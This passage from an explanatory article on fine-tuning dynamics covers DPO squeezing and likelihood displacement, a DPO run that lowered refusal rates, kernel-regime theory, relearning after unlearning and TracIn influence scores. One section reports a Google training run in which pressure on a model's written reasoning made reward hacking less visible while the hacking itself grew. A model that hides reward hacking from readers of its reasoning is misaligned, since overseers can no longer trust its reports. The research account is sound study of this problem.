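π_i > Σπ² − π_j,

where the sum runs over all the answers. Here the sum of squares is 0.538. Training against answer 4 sets the bar at 0.528, which only answer 1 clears. Training against answer 1 sets it below zero, so every other answer clears it.

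Ren and Sutherland prove part of this for softmax regression, a model in which the internal features stay fixed and only the final layer changes. For any starting probabilities and any step size, the answer trained against loses probability and the most likely remaining answer gains some. They also prove that if all the answers start equally likely, the remaining answers gain equally.

They describe the rest as trends. More likely answers tend to gain probability, and less likely ones tend to lose it. More answers lose probability when the model starts with most of its probability on a few answers, or when the rejected answer is already unlikely. The small-step rule has the same pattern, because concentrating probability raises the sum of squares and an unlikely rejected answer subtracts little from it. None of this is proven for a language model whose internal features change during training.

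They also ran simulations with 50 possible answers. When all the answers were equally likely, the probability taken from the rejected answer spread evenly over the others. When several answers were likely, a training step against the most likely one moved its probability to the other likely ones and left the rest almost unchanged. A step against an answer with a probability of about 10⁻⁵ raised the probability of only the most likely answer, and even the other likely answers became less likely.

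### Rejected answers from the model itself

The contrast between answers 1 and 4 gives one reason why on-policy training may do less harm. When a model writes its own rejected answers, it mostly uses tokens to which it gives high probability. It would write answer 1 seven times in ten and answer 4 once in a hundred. Answers from another model or a person more often contain tokens to which the trained model gives very low probability. Squeezing happens token by token, so the probability of each token matters, rather than that of the whole answer.

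Sampling from the model reduces squeezing but does not rule it out. The model would write answer 2 one time in five, yet a step of size 1 against that answer raises the probability of answer 1 from 0.70 to 0.88 and lowers that of answer 3 from 0.09 to 0.06. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this problem in reinforcement learning. Penalising a wrong token raises the logit of each alternative in proportion to its probability, so repeated penalties favour the dominant line of reasoning over valid but rarer ones.

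The dominant answer, answer 1 in the example, may also be wrong, in which case penalizing answer 2 makes that mistake more likely. *Gradient Coupling* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning for AI agents, warns that a negative gradient might encourage a mistake in this way, through squeezing. Methods such as GRPO also push the model towards rewarded answers at the same time, which can offset the effect, so the example shows a tendency but does not predict the outcome of a whole training run.

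### What happened in language models

To look for squeezing in real DPO runs, Ren and Sutherland checked where the missing probability went. At each position in the preferred answer, they gave the model the answer's earlier words and recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token. They added these up to get the log-likelihood of what they call the greedy answer. Over 8 epochs (passes through the training data) of off-policy DPO, this log-likelihood rose from −113 to −63, while the other answers they tracked became less likely. SFT raised the log-likelihood of the answers it trained on by less than that.

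Each token in the greedy answer is the model's top choice given the preceding words of the preferred answer. The model would not write the greedy answer itself, because its tokens are not chosen to follow one another. The greedy answer's log-likelihood measures how strongly the model favours its top choice at each position, even if that choice is a bad one. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this sharpening could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

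The order in which the other answers' probabilities fell fits the account of two opposed pushes. The preferred answer fell more slowly than its rephrasings, which training did not directly push up. The rejected answer fell faster than its own rephrasings, and those fell faster than rephrasings of the preferred answer. So the model was still learning to separate the two kinds of answer while making both less likely.

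Longer SFT before DPO made the later fall steeper. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to SFT concentrating the model's probabilities and making the rejected answers less likely, both of which should strengthen squeezing. But many kinds of training make a model more confident in its top choices, so a rising greedy likelihood is weak evidence for squeezing. Changing the rejected answer's probability before DPO is a better test.

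### Training on both answers first

They applied their remedy to a Qwen1.5 model with 1.8 billion weights, training it on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones during SFT and then running the usual DPO. This teaches the model answers that DPO will train against, but it also makes those answers less rare when DPO begins, so the push against them should squeeze the others less.

They compared this model with one that had ordinary SFT, training both on Anthropic-HH and testing them on 1,000 questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku judged which model's answer was better.

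| Epochs of DPO | Win rate of the remedy, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Win rate of the remedy, Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.473 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.652 | 0.515 |
| 4 | 0.693 | 0.605 |
| 6 | 0.667 | 0.543 |

Before DPO, the remedy made the model slightly worse, as we would expect after training on rejected answers. After DPO, it was ahead at every point, by a margin that depended on the judge. With about 1,000 comparisons, sampling error alone is around 1.6 percentage points, so the win rate of 0.515 after two epochs, with Claude as judge, is hard to tell from a tie. The results after four epochs are clear.

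The probabilities also moved as predicted. With the remedy, the greedy answer became less likely when DPO began, because the rejected answers were now often the model's top choice. The greedy answer ended less likely than in the ordinary run, and the other answers fell more slowly. However, adding the rejected answers doubled the number of SFT examples, so the two models also differed in how much training they received. The researchers left degenerate answers, such as endless repetition, out of the comparison, so the win rates omit one harm that squeezing might cause. They say these answers were less common with the remedy but give no count.

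Ordinary DPO, without the remedy, still improved the model despite squeezing. After four epochs, the model beat its pre-DPO version in 67 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo and 64 percent of those judged by Claude. A fall in the probability of the training set's preferred answers therefore does not by itself mean that the model is getting worse.

### When the two answers are too similar

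The four-answer example leaves out DPO's upward push on the preferred answer. Suppose answer 2 is preferred and answer 4 is rejected. The step adds 1 to the logit of answer 2, subtracts 1 from the logit of answer 4 and leaves the other two unchanged, because the terms in the two answers' gradients that depend on the current probabilities cancel. The probability of answer 2 rises from 0.20 to about 0.41.

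Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, prove that DPO never makes the preferred answer less likely in the simple setting that Ren and Sutherland analyse, where both one-token answers follow the same prompt and the internal features are fixed. Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel when both answers have the same context, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. The contexts differ in longer answers, because once the two answers diverge, every later token follows different text. Ren and Sutherland leave the interaction between the pushes to future work.

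Yet in real models, the preferred answer can become less likely even when it is one token long. Razin and colleagues, who call a fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*, asked models whether they agreed with a statement, using a single prompt for each DPO run. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the gains went mainly to other forms of the same word, such as lowercase "yes".

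Similar results appeared in models that had skipped SFT. These results show that several causes proposed earlier are not necessary, including prior SFT, answers that are several tokens long, and conflicts between training examples.

Their explanation starts from the last layer, where the model summarises the text so far in a *hidden vector* (a list of numbers) and has one output vector for each token. A token's logit is the dot product of the hidden vector and that token's output vector. Training changes the hidden vector, which the simple setting held fixed. A DPO step moves it in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's. This raises the logit of any token whose output vector points in that direction, whether or not it means the same as the preferred token.

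Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 0) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes", where a negative first number marks a word of denial. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). If a step moves the hidden vector by that amount, the logit of "No" stays the same, "Never" loses 2 and "Yes" gains 2. The probability of "No" then falls from 0.85 to about 0.53, "Never" falls from 0.05 to about 0.004, and "Yes" rises from 0.10 to about 0.46. "No" is now much further ahead of "Never", as DPO requires, but the subtraction has removed the denial that the two words share, and "Yes" has gained the most.

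For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden vectors at every position. Let H⁺ be the sum of these vectors over the preferred answer and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one. The *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) is

H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺.

A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly, relative to the size of H⁺. These dot products are the last layer's contribution to the kernel from the previous section. The first measures how strongly the push against the rejected answer affects the preferred answer, and the second measures how strongly the push toward the preferred answer affects that same answer. The exact formula also weights each pair of positions by the model's errors at those positions. The score sets these weights to one because most of them are positive.

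To test the score, the researchers ranked the pairs in two public datasets and trained three models on groups of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred answers fell during training. Training on groups with low scores made their preferred answers more likely. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of the two answers' final hidden vectors predicted the drops in probability.

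The raw score partly reflects length. Hidden vectors for different answers nearly always have positive dot products, so a long rejected answer tends to raise the score. Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version in their safety experiment.

### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

In that experiment, the researchers tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request in the training part of the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one of the two was a refusal, the researchers marked it as the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

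The models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70 percent of the pairs both answers were refusals. In those pairs, DPO trained each model to prefer one refusal to another. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama, and it fell by similar amounts on requests held back for testing. Refusal was the only aim of the training, so a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

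Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores made refusals rise instead of fall. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which adds pressure to make the preferred answer more likely, also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. Pairs in which both answers were refusals, or neither was, tended to have the highest scores, and training on either kind alone reduced refusals.

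These pairs were on-policy. The researchers also trained on an off-policy set of answers that other models had written and people had labelled, and it caused no displacement. This is the reverse of what we would expect if only the rejected answer's rarity mattered. Two answers sampled from one model can avoid very unlikely tokens but still be nearly the same.

### How far the two explanations agree

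In both accounts, DPO rewards only the gap between two answers, and training against the rejected one also affects answers that nobody intended to change. Ren and Sutherland consider the two papers' conclusions well aligned, but Razin and colleagues argue that squeezing does not fully explain why preferred answers become less likely.

Squeezing is worst when the rejected answer is very unlikely, while displacement through the hidden vectors is worst when the model represents the two answers in a pair similarly. They also move probability to different places. Squeezing moves it to the model's current top choice, so it cannot explain the one-token experiments, where "No" and "Yes" were the top choices, with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.99, and still lost most of their probability.

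The similarity account also has gaps. Its theorems describe the direction of change at one instant and treat the hidden vectors as if training could set each freely. For long answers, Razin and colleagues say it is hard to describe in general which answers will gain probability. Ren and Sutherland address that question directly by measuring the greedy answer. Both mechanisms probably operate in an ordinary DPO run, but neither paper measures how much each contributes to the good answer's fall in probability.

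When a task has many acceptable answers, the preferred answer can lose probability without much harm, but in mathematics few answers are correct, so almost any displacement is harmful. Razin and colleagues suggest that this may explain earlier reports that DPO worsened results on mathematics and reasoning tests. They do not claim that harmful displacement always occurs, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully in many models.

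### Limiting the push

Several later methods weaken the negative push instead of choosing different data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) repeats Ren and Sutherland's five softmax simulations and again finds the most extreme squeezing when the rejected answer is already unlikely. It adds a gate that limits the update only when a probability falls below a threshold. SLiC, an older alternative to DPO, has a related safeguard. Its loss becomes zero once the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities reaches a set size, so the push stops.

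*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes where training calculates the gradient. Sharpness-aware minimization usually calculates it at a point shifted slightly from the current one toward higher loss. The paper proves a version of the squeezing result and reproduces the effect in a three-class example where only one class gains probability. According to its analysis, the shift should be reversed for the rejected answer, giving it the same sign as the effective learning rate, to counteract the squeezing.

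Simulations of this kind confirm the softmax calculation and show that a fix works against the effect it targets, but they do not show how much squeezing contributes to displacement in language models. A gate that responds to low probability would also fail to act on two refusals that are equally likely under the model, which was the harmful case in the safety experiment.

### Less text about a behaviour, but no less of the behaviour

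Training can make a text rarer without removing the behaviour it describes. One example is a Google training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its final answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google looked for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

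The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A reader who relied on the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

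Google measured words and solutions, not the probabilities of competing answers, so these figures do not test squeezing or displacement. In a similar run without the pressure on written reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the pressure caused the drop in the first run.

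## Why the outputs do not determine what training does next

The kernel can change at every step, so we can't predict a whole fine-tuning run by summing the one-step formula with the initial kernel. Someone who sees only the model's outputs can't compute even the first term of that sum, because the outputs don't determine the kernel.

### Two models with the same output

A model with two weights, a and b, shows both problems. Its output on its only prompt is the number f = a·b, and the target is 2. The loss is ½(f − 2)², the error e is f − 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. A small change in a changes f by b times as much, and a small change in b changes f by a times as much, so the Jacobian is (b, a) and the kernel is a² + b².

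Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, a and b, and the target is 2. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both give an output of 1, so the error is −1 in both cases. One step of gradient descent adds 0.1b to a and 0.1a to b, which changes the output to 1.21 for the first pair and 1.435 for the second.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | (1, 1) | (2, 0.5) |
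| Output before | 1 | 1 |
| Kernel before | 2 | 4.25 |
| Weights after one step | (1.1, 1.1) | (2.05, 0.7) |
| Output after one step | 1.21 | 1.435 |
| Kernel after one step | 2.42 | 4.69 |

The second output moves more than twice as far as the first, although the two models gave the same outputs before the update. With the correct kernel for each model, the one-step formula predicts 1.2 and 1.425, which are both off by only 0.01. Predictions over several steps are less accurate if we ignore changes in the kernel. If we keep the first model's kernel at its starting value of 2, each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and the predicted output after five steps is 1.67. The actual output is 1.81.

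The sum does work when it uses Jacobians recomputed along the training path. Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, tested this on the original training of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, using 51 public checkpoints. He reconstructed the change in the model's logits on 128 test texts and scored each reconstruction by R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. When he combined all the recorded weight changes with the Jacobian from the start of training, R² was −0.018. With Jacobians from along the path, it was 0.967, even though he kept only the 20 directions of weight movement that mattered most for the outputs.

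That 20-direction version never reproduced the trained model's top choice of next token, because R² counts all 50,304 logits and the top choice depends only on the largest. Using the complete weight changes, with eight points between each pair of checkpoints, brought agreement on the top token to 97.7 percent. Summing first-order steps therefore works, but it requires the weights from the whole run, so it can't forecast training. The starting Jacobian failed for a model that began with random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a trained model and may change it much less.

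### The closure problem

For squared loss and extremely small steps, the error obeys an exact equation:

ė = −Me.

Here ė is how fast the error changes per unit of training time (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), and M is the kernel, taken over all the inputs at once. In the two-weight model, M is a² + b². The equation holds for any network, however nonlinear. For the loss that language models use, the error vector G from the one-step formula replaces e on the right, and the left side becomes the rate of change of the logits.

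To use the equation for longer than an instant, we need to know how M will change. M is built from the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Its rate of change depends on the second derivatives, whose rate of change depends on the third, and so on. Zhang and colleagues call this the *closure problem* in their 2026 paper on function space. The error and the kernel do not form a closed system, so their current values do not determine their future ones.

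In the model f = a·b, the output and the kernel M together determine everything that follows, because M changes at the rate −4ef, which we can calculate from the output. This is no longer true if we add one more weight, c, so that f = a·b + c, and keep the same target and learning rate. The kernel is now a² + b² + 1.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (a, b, c) before | (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 2) |
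| Output and kernel before | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Output and kernel after one step | 1.31 and 3.42 | 1.29 and 2.62 |
| Output after two steps | 1.55 | 1.47 |

The two settings start with the same error and the same kernel but then diverge. In the first, a and b have the same sign, so raising their product makes both larger, which increases the effect each has on the output. In the second, they have opposite signs, so the step shrinks both towards zero. With a single prompt, both models eventually reach 2. In a network with many prompts, M also determines how much training on one prompt changes the others, so two models whose kernels develop differently can give different answers to prompts outside the training data.

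Random variation between minibatches is a second reason for divergence. Noise shifts the average of a curved function. If a weight is 0.9 half the time and 1.1 the other half, its average is 1, but the average of its square is 1.01. Zhang and colleagues show that the size of this shift in a network's outputs depends on second derivatives, which the error and M do not determine. In the three-weight model, the kind of noise they study pushes the output up at the first setting and down at the second.

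Researchers have found several ways to make predictions anyway, each of which gives something up.

### Freezing the kernel

If M stays constant, we can solve the equation for the whole run at once:

e(t) = exp(−Mt) e(0).

The error splits into independent patterns, the eigenvectors of M, and each shrinks exponentially at a fixed rate given by its eigenvalue. We could calculate every output at any point in training from measurements made before training. Researchers call this the *kernel regime*, or "lazy" training.

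Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that infinitely wide networks, with suitably scaled random starting weights, train in this regime. Simon and colleagues explain that the weights and hidden representations in such a network barely change, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. We can see this by giving the toy model n pairs of weights instead of one and dividing the sum of their products by √n. The kernel becomes the average of a² + b² over the pairs, and its rate of change becomes −4ef/n. With 10,000 pairs, an output of 1 and a kernel of 2, one step takes the output to 1.2 as before, but the kernel rises only to about 2.00004.

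Real networks have finite width, and fine-tuning starts from trained weights. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* gives conditions under which the kernel regime could apply anyway. The main condition is that the task should be "natural" for the pretrained model, meaning that the model's error on the task before fine-tuning should shrink to zero as the model gets wider. If the model can nearly do the task already, its weights need to move only a little. The theorem also requires that the outputs stay finite as the width grows and that fine-tuning can still change them.

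A well-chosen prompt helps meet the main condition by turning the task into something the model did in pretraining. To classify a film review, for instance, the researchers added "It was" and a blank after the review, and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. The usual alternative at the time was to attach a new output layer and use no prompt. With that method, the frozen kernel's accuracy was as much as 16 percentage points below that of fine-tuning, on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points.

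They tested 14 language tasks on RoBERTa-base, a model trained to fill in missing words. Each training set had 16 or 64 examples per class, and they repeated every test on five random samples. First they asked whether a classifier built from the starting kernel could reach at least 90 percent of fine-tuning's performance. These are some of the results with 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent:

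| Task | Accuracy of fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy of the frozen kernel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| The same, for varied kinds of text (MNLI) | 68.7 | 60.4 |

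According to the paper's summary, the frozen kernel can consistently solve 12 of the 14 tasks. That count is slightly generous, since the last three tasks in the table fell short of 90 percent on all five samples.

A frozen kernel can match fine-tuning's accuracy even if fine-tuning works differently, so the researchers also examined the fine-tuned models themselves. They applied the starting Jacobian to the total change in weights and checked whether this recovered at least half of the improvement. They also compared the kernel before and after fine-tuning. Eight tasks consistently passed, including most of the sentiment tasks. Five consistently failed: TREC, SNLI, MNLI, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and MPQA (whether a short phrase is positive or negative). On AG News, the frozen kernel did well, but fine-tuning with Adam did not behave like a kernel method. The researchers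 attribute this to the high learning rate that gave the best accuracy.

These tests are loose. Recovering half of an improvement leaves a lot unexplained, and the limit of 2 on the kernel's relative change would let a typical entry triple. The researchers say they set the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

They blame the failures on poor prompts. The TREC prompt was little more than a colon, and the MPQA prompt was meant to follow a full sentence, but MPQA examples were often only one or two words long. This is a conjecture, and some of the results fit it badly. The frozen kernel did poorly on SNLI and MNLI, even though the pretrained model already did much better than chance on both. It could often solve QNLI and RTE, another test of implication, where the pretrained model was close to chance. They call this "a deeper mystery".

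Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, studied training in two stages, in which the first stage adjusts only the final layer and the second adjusts the whole network. They found that the first stage makes the predictions more accurate, so the errors that drive the second stage are smaller. It also makes the final layer's weights larger. If those weights double, the features need to change only half as much to produce a given change in the logits. Both effects keep the features closer to where they started.

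Simon and colleagues cite the 14-task study and Ren and Sutherland's work as evidence that language-model fine-tuning is nearly linear, but neither supports a claim that broad. Ren and Sutherland assumed only that relative influence is stable, not that the kernel is constant. The 14-task study covers one model that fills in blanks, trained on at most a few hundred examples in most of its tests. Accuracy on a classification task is also a much coarser target than the probability of a particular answer. The study therefore doesn't show that training is nearly linear in an SFT run on two million long answers, or in reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems it used to fail.

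### Limits in which the features change

The kernel of a very wide network can still change during training. Suppose we divide the sum in the toy model with n pairs of weights by n instead of √n, and multiply the learning rate by n to compensate. The effective kernel then changes at the rate −4ef for any n, just as it did with a single pair. Each weight has to move further because it has less effect on the output.

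Simon and colleagues describe how several groups used this kind of scaling to study infinitely wide networks that still undergo *feature learning*, in which the internal representations adapt to the data. The theory describes the distribution of the whole population of neurons instead of tracking each one. The scale of the output matters in finite networks too. In an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that Simon's group reproduced, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a smaller one. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, the hidden weights grew and clustered around the directions that the smaller network used. With a factor of 30, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved.

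The original two-weight model shows how much a changing kernel can alter a prediction. Suppose a and b both start at 0.1, so the output is 0.01 and the kernel 0.02, and the learning rate is 0.01. If the kernel stayed at 0.02, the output would take about 3,400 steps to reach 1, half its target of 2. It takes only about 130, because the kernel grows with the output. The output is almost flat at first, then rises quickly and levels off. With a target of 0.5, the output needs about 390 steps to get halfway. A network made of many such pairs would therefore learn its largest components first and the smaller ones later.

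In 2014, Saxe and colleagues proved that deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, learn the strongest relations between inputs and outputs first. Later researchers have proved that nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods to learn certain simple targets, because the networks learn which features of the input matter.

These solutions require drastic simplifications, such as inputs drawn from a bell curve or layers without nonlinearities. Simon and colleagues say that each captures "a slice" of nonlinear learning and that nobody has found a framework to unify them. Researchers also haven't settled which limit to use. Infinitely deep networks behave differently depending on whether each layer's contribution shrinks in proportion to the depth or to its square root, and realistic transformers reach qualitatively different solutions under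 the two choices. Solvable limits can reveal where a frozen kernel would be misleading, but nobody can yet use them to predict what a fine-tuned model will answer.

### Tracking more quantities, or averaging over them

In the three-weight model, the output and the kernel determine all later outputs once we also record c. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work that does the same thing on a larger scale, adding higher-order quantities until, for a particular model or regime, the quantities together determine how they all change. But in the three-weight model this takes three numbers, so the description is no shorter than a list of the weights. The approach is useful only if a short list of quantities can replace billions of weights, and nobody has found such a list for fine-tuning a language model.

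Zhang and colleagues propose instead to keep the error and M, treat everything else about the weights as random, and average over it. They define a function's *parameter multiplicity* as the number of weight settings that produce it, counting more heavily the settings that training visits often. A second matrix, B, describes how fast the multiplicity falls as the function changes in each direction. A small entry means that many weight settings can produce the change.

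From this they derive a quantity, analogous to a free energy in physics, that noisy training should tend to lower:

½σ² log det(M⁻¹ + B),

where σ² is the strength of the noise and det is the determinant. Suppose M can learn two directions at speeds 4 and 1, and the matching values of B are 1 and 3. The part that depends on how we pair them is the product of 1 + mb over the two directions. If the faster speed goes with the smaller value of B, the product is (1 + 4)(1 + 3) = 20. The opposite pairing gives (1 + 12)(1 + 1) = 26. The first is lower, so on this account noise favours a kernel that learns fastest in the directions that the most weight settings can produce.

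Zhang and colleagues link these directions to smoothness in networks built from ReLU units, which are either off or linear. Such a network can bend only where a unit switches on or off, so a rapidly varying function needs many precisely placed switches. For one-dimensional inputs, doubling a wave's frequency multiplies the penalty they assign to it by 16. This would explain why networks tend to learn smooth functions first, even while the kernel is changing.

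The derivation assumes squared loss and noise of equal strength in every relevant direction of function space. It also holds the optimiser, its settings and the data distribution fixed throughout training. Ordinary language-model training uses a different loss and usually a changing learning rate, and Adam stores information about past gradients that the error and M do not contain. Zhang and colleagues discuss the last two problems. They also say that minibatch noise from a finite dataset is uneven, which might change the preference they derive.

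They report no experiments on language models, but they suggest testing the prediction directly by training similar networks with and without noise to the same loss and then comparing their kernels. The predicted effect should vanish without noise. Even if the prediction holds, it describes a tendency across many possible weight settings, while a developer has only one of them.

### Models that forgot equally well

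Research on *unlearning*, which tries to remove specific material from a trained model, offers evidence that language models with similar outputs can respond differently to further training. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) applied several unlearning methods to Llama models that had learned facts about invented authors. They then briefly trained every model further in the same way and measured how much of the removed material came back.

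The recall score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model needs less of the original answer as a cue to complete the rest exactly. Two of the methods, NPO and RMU, are particularly closely matched on the model with three billion weights. NPO is a relative of DPO that trains against the unwanted answers, while RMU changes the model's internal representations of the material. The table shows scores averaged over three amounts of removed material, along with the scores of a model that had never learned that material.

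| | NPO | RMU | Never learned the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved in weights during unlearning | 1.506 | 1.488 | – |
| General performance after unlearning | 0.663 | 0.664 | 0.658 |
| Recall after unlearning | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.064 |
| Recall after the same further training | 0.281 | 0.755 | 0.082 |

After unlearning, the RMU model looked slightly better than the NPO model, but it recovered much more of the material during later training. The model that had never learned the material barely improved, so fresh learning explains little of the other two models' recall. Their weights must have kept traces of the material that the recall score did not detect. The gap was similar on the one-billion-weight model, with final scores of 0.331 for NPO and 0.742 for RMU.

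These figures come from the most demanding of three kinds of further training. In the other two, the larger models finished much closer together, at 0.108 and 0.123 in one and 0.175 and 0.139 in the other, where RMU did better. So a hidden difference between two models may show up under one kind of training but not another. Chen and colleagues measured how much returned after a fixed amount of training and did not track relearning throughout. We can read their result as a difference in average speed.

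How far a model's weights had moved did not determine whether it would relearn. Earlier researchers had suggested that models further from their original weights should be harder to restore. Across 30 models that still worked properly, the rank correlation between distance and the amount relearned was −0.36, where −1 would mean that models that had moved further always relearned less. Excluding the models made with Chen and colleagues' own unlearning method, the correlation was −0.10. One method that deletes parts of the network moved the three-billion-weight model's weights by 191.9, more than 120 times as far as NPO, but still ended with a higher recall score, 0.443.

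Chen and colleagues propose a different measure, based on whether the update falls on weights that matter more for the removed material than for everything else. It does better across all 30 models, with a correlation of −0.78. But they acknowledge that it is more reliable at separating methods that change a few selected weights from methods that change nearly all of them than at ranking the methods in the second group. It also gives RMU a better score than NPO, which is the wrong order for the comparison in the table.

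Unlike the three-weight model, the experiment does not show that models with identical outputs can respond differently to further training. The NPO and RMU models had similar average scores, but their full output probabilities surely differed, and a more thorough test of the outputs might have revealed which model would relearn more. But any evaluation samples only a small part of a model's output function, so passing a test of forgetting is weak evidence about how the model will behave after further training.

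### Whether coarse laws are enough

Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued that deep learning will have a similar kind of theory, which they call *learning mechanics*. It would use the equations of training to make testable numerical predictions about coarse statistics such as the average loss. If some coarse statistics obey laws of their own, we may be able to predict them despite the closure problem.

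One of their examples concerns *sharpness*, which is how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent overshoots by more at each step if the sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. During full-batch training, which uses all the data at every step, a typical network's sharpness rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. Researchers have traced this to the third derivatives of the loss, which cause the overshooting to push the weights towards flatter regions. In the model f = a·b, the sharpness at a solution is the kernel a² + b², so we can use a law about sharpness to bound how large the kernel grows without tracking every weight.

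Other laws already have practical uses. The loss of a large language model falls predictably as a power of the model's size and the amounts of data and computation. Developers can also use theories of infinitely wide networks to tune the learning rate on a narrow transformer and reuse it on a wide one. But nobody can reliably calculate the exponents in these scaling laws from the data and the architecture, and Simon and colleagues list this among their open problems.

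They also answer the objection that decades of work have produced no such theory, arguing that the most informative systems are recent and that experiments on them are cheap. They accept that a theory of large language models will take a long time, but expect partial theories to be useful before then.

The most important objection to explaining particular behaviours with coarse statistics is that they average away the relevant details. A model that has begun to call sand vermilion could have almost the same average loss as one that has not. NPO and RMU moved the weights by nearly equal distances and left models with nearly equal general performance, but these measurements did not predict how differently the models would relearn. Simon and colleagues concede part of this objection. They expect learning mechanics to be "too low-level" to answer questions about meaning by itself, and note how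 hard it would be to write a formula that tells pictures of dogs from pictures of cats.

They propose dividing the work among three fields. Learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability, which looks for understandable parts inside trained networks, would be its biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality would be its psychology. Researchers have begun to connect the first two, for example by explaining how small networks learn modular arithmetic or how a model comes to copy patterns from earlier in a text. These behaviours are much simpler than a habit of refusing harmless requests or agreeing with the user.

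A coarse theory could still help predict a particular answer indirectly, by estimating how long a model's kernel will stay nearly constant during a given fine-tuning run. During that period, a developer could predict the answer from Jacobians measured before training. The developer would have to measure them on the right prompts, though, and the theory gives no way to choose those prompts.

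## Tracing an output back to training examples

Suppose a fine-tuned model says that sand is vermilion, and we want to know which training examples made that answer more likely. Sun and colleagues knew which examples to check because they had added the odd text themselves, but a developer with two million training examples has to estimate each one's effect.

The developer could ask how far an example pushed the model towards the answer during training, or how much less likely the answer would be without that example. As Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, these questions have different answers when the data contain near copies of a text. Every copy pushes the model towards the answer, but deleting one changes little because the others remain.

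### Adding up the pushes

TracIn measures how much each training example raised or lowered the loss on a *query* (the prompt and answer we want to explain). If training uses one example per step, we can record the query's loss before and after each step and credit the change to the example used in that step. These credits add up to the total change in the query's loss over the run.

Measuring every query after every step would be far too slow. TracIn therefore estimates each drop as the learning rate times the dot product of two loss gradients, one for the training example and one for the query. (This is the kernel from the one-step formula, combined with the errors on both examples.) It also replaces the full list of steps with a few saved checkpoints θ₁, θ₂ and so on:

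TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(q, θᵢ).

A positive score means that training on example z lowered the loss on query q. A negative score means that it raised it.

In a small digit classifier, the estimated and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. The choice of checkpoints mattered more than the error in these estimates. One checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum better than the final checkpoint did, because gradients are tiny once the loss flattens.

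Pruthi and colleagues also gave wrong labels to 10 percent of a set of small photographs and ranked each photograph by its influence on its own loss. More than 80 percent of the wrong labels were in the top fifth of the ranking. The ranking is useful for cleaning data, but the experiment didn't test whether the scores predict the effect of removing an example and retraining.

### Correcting for the other examples

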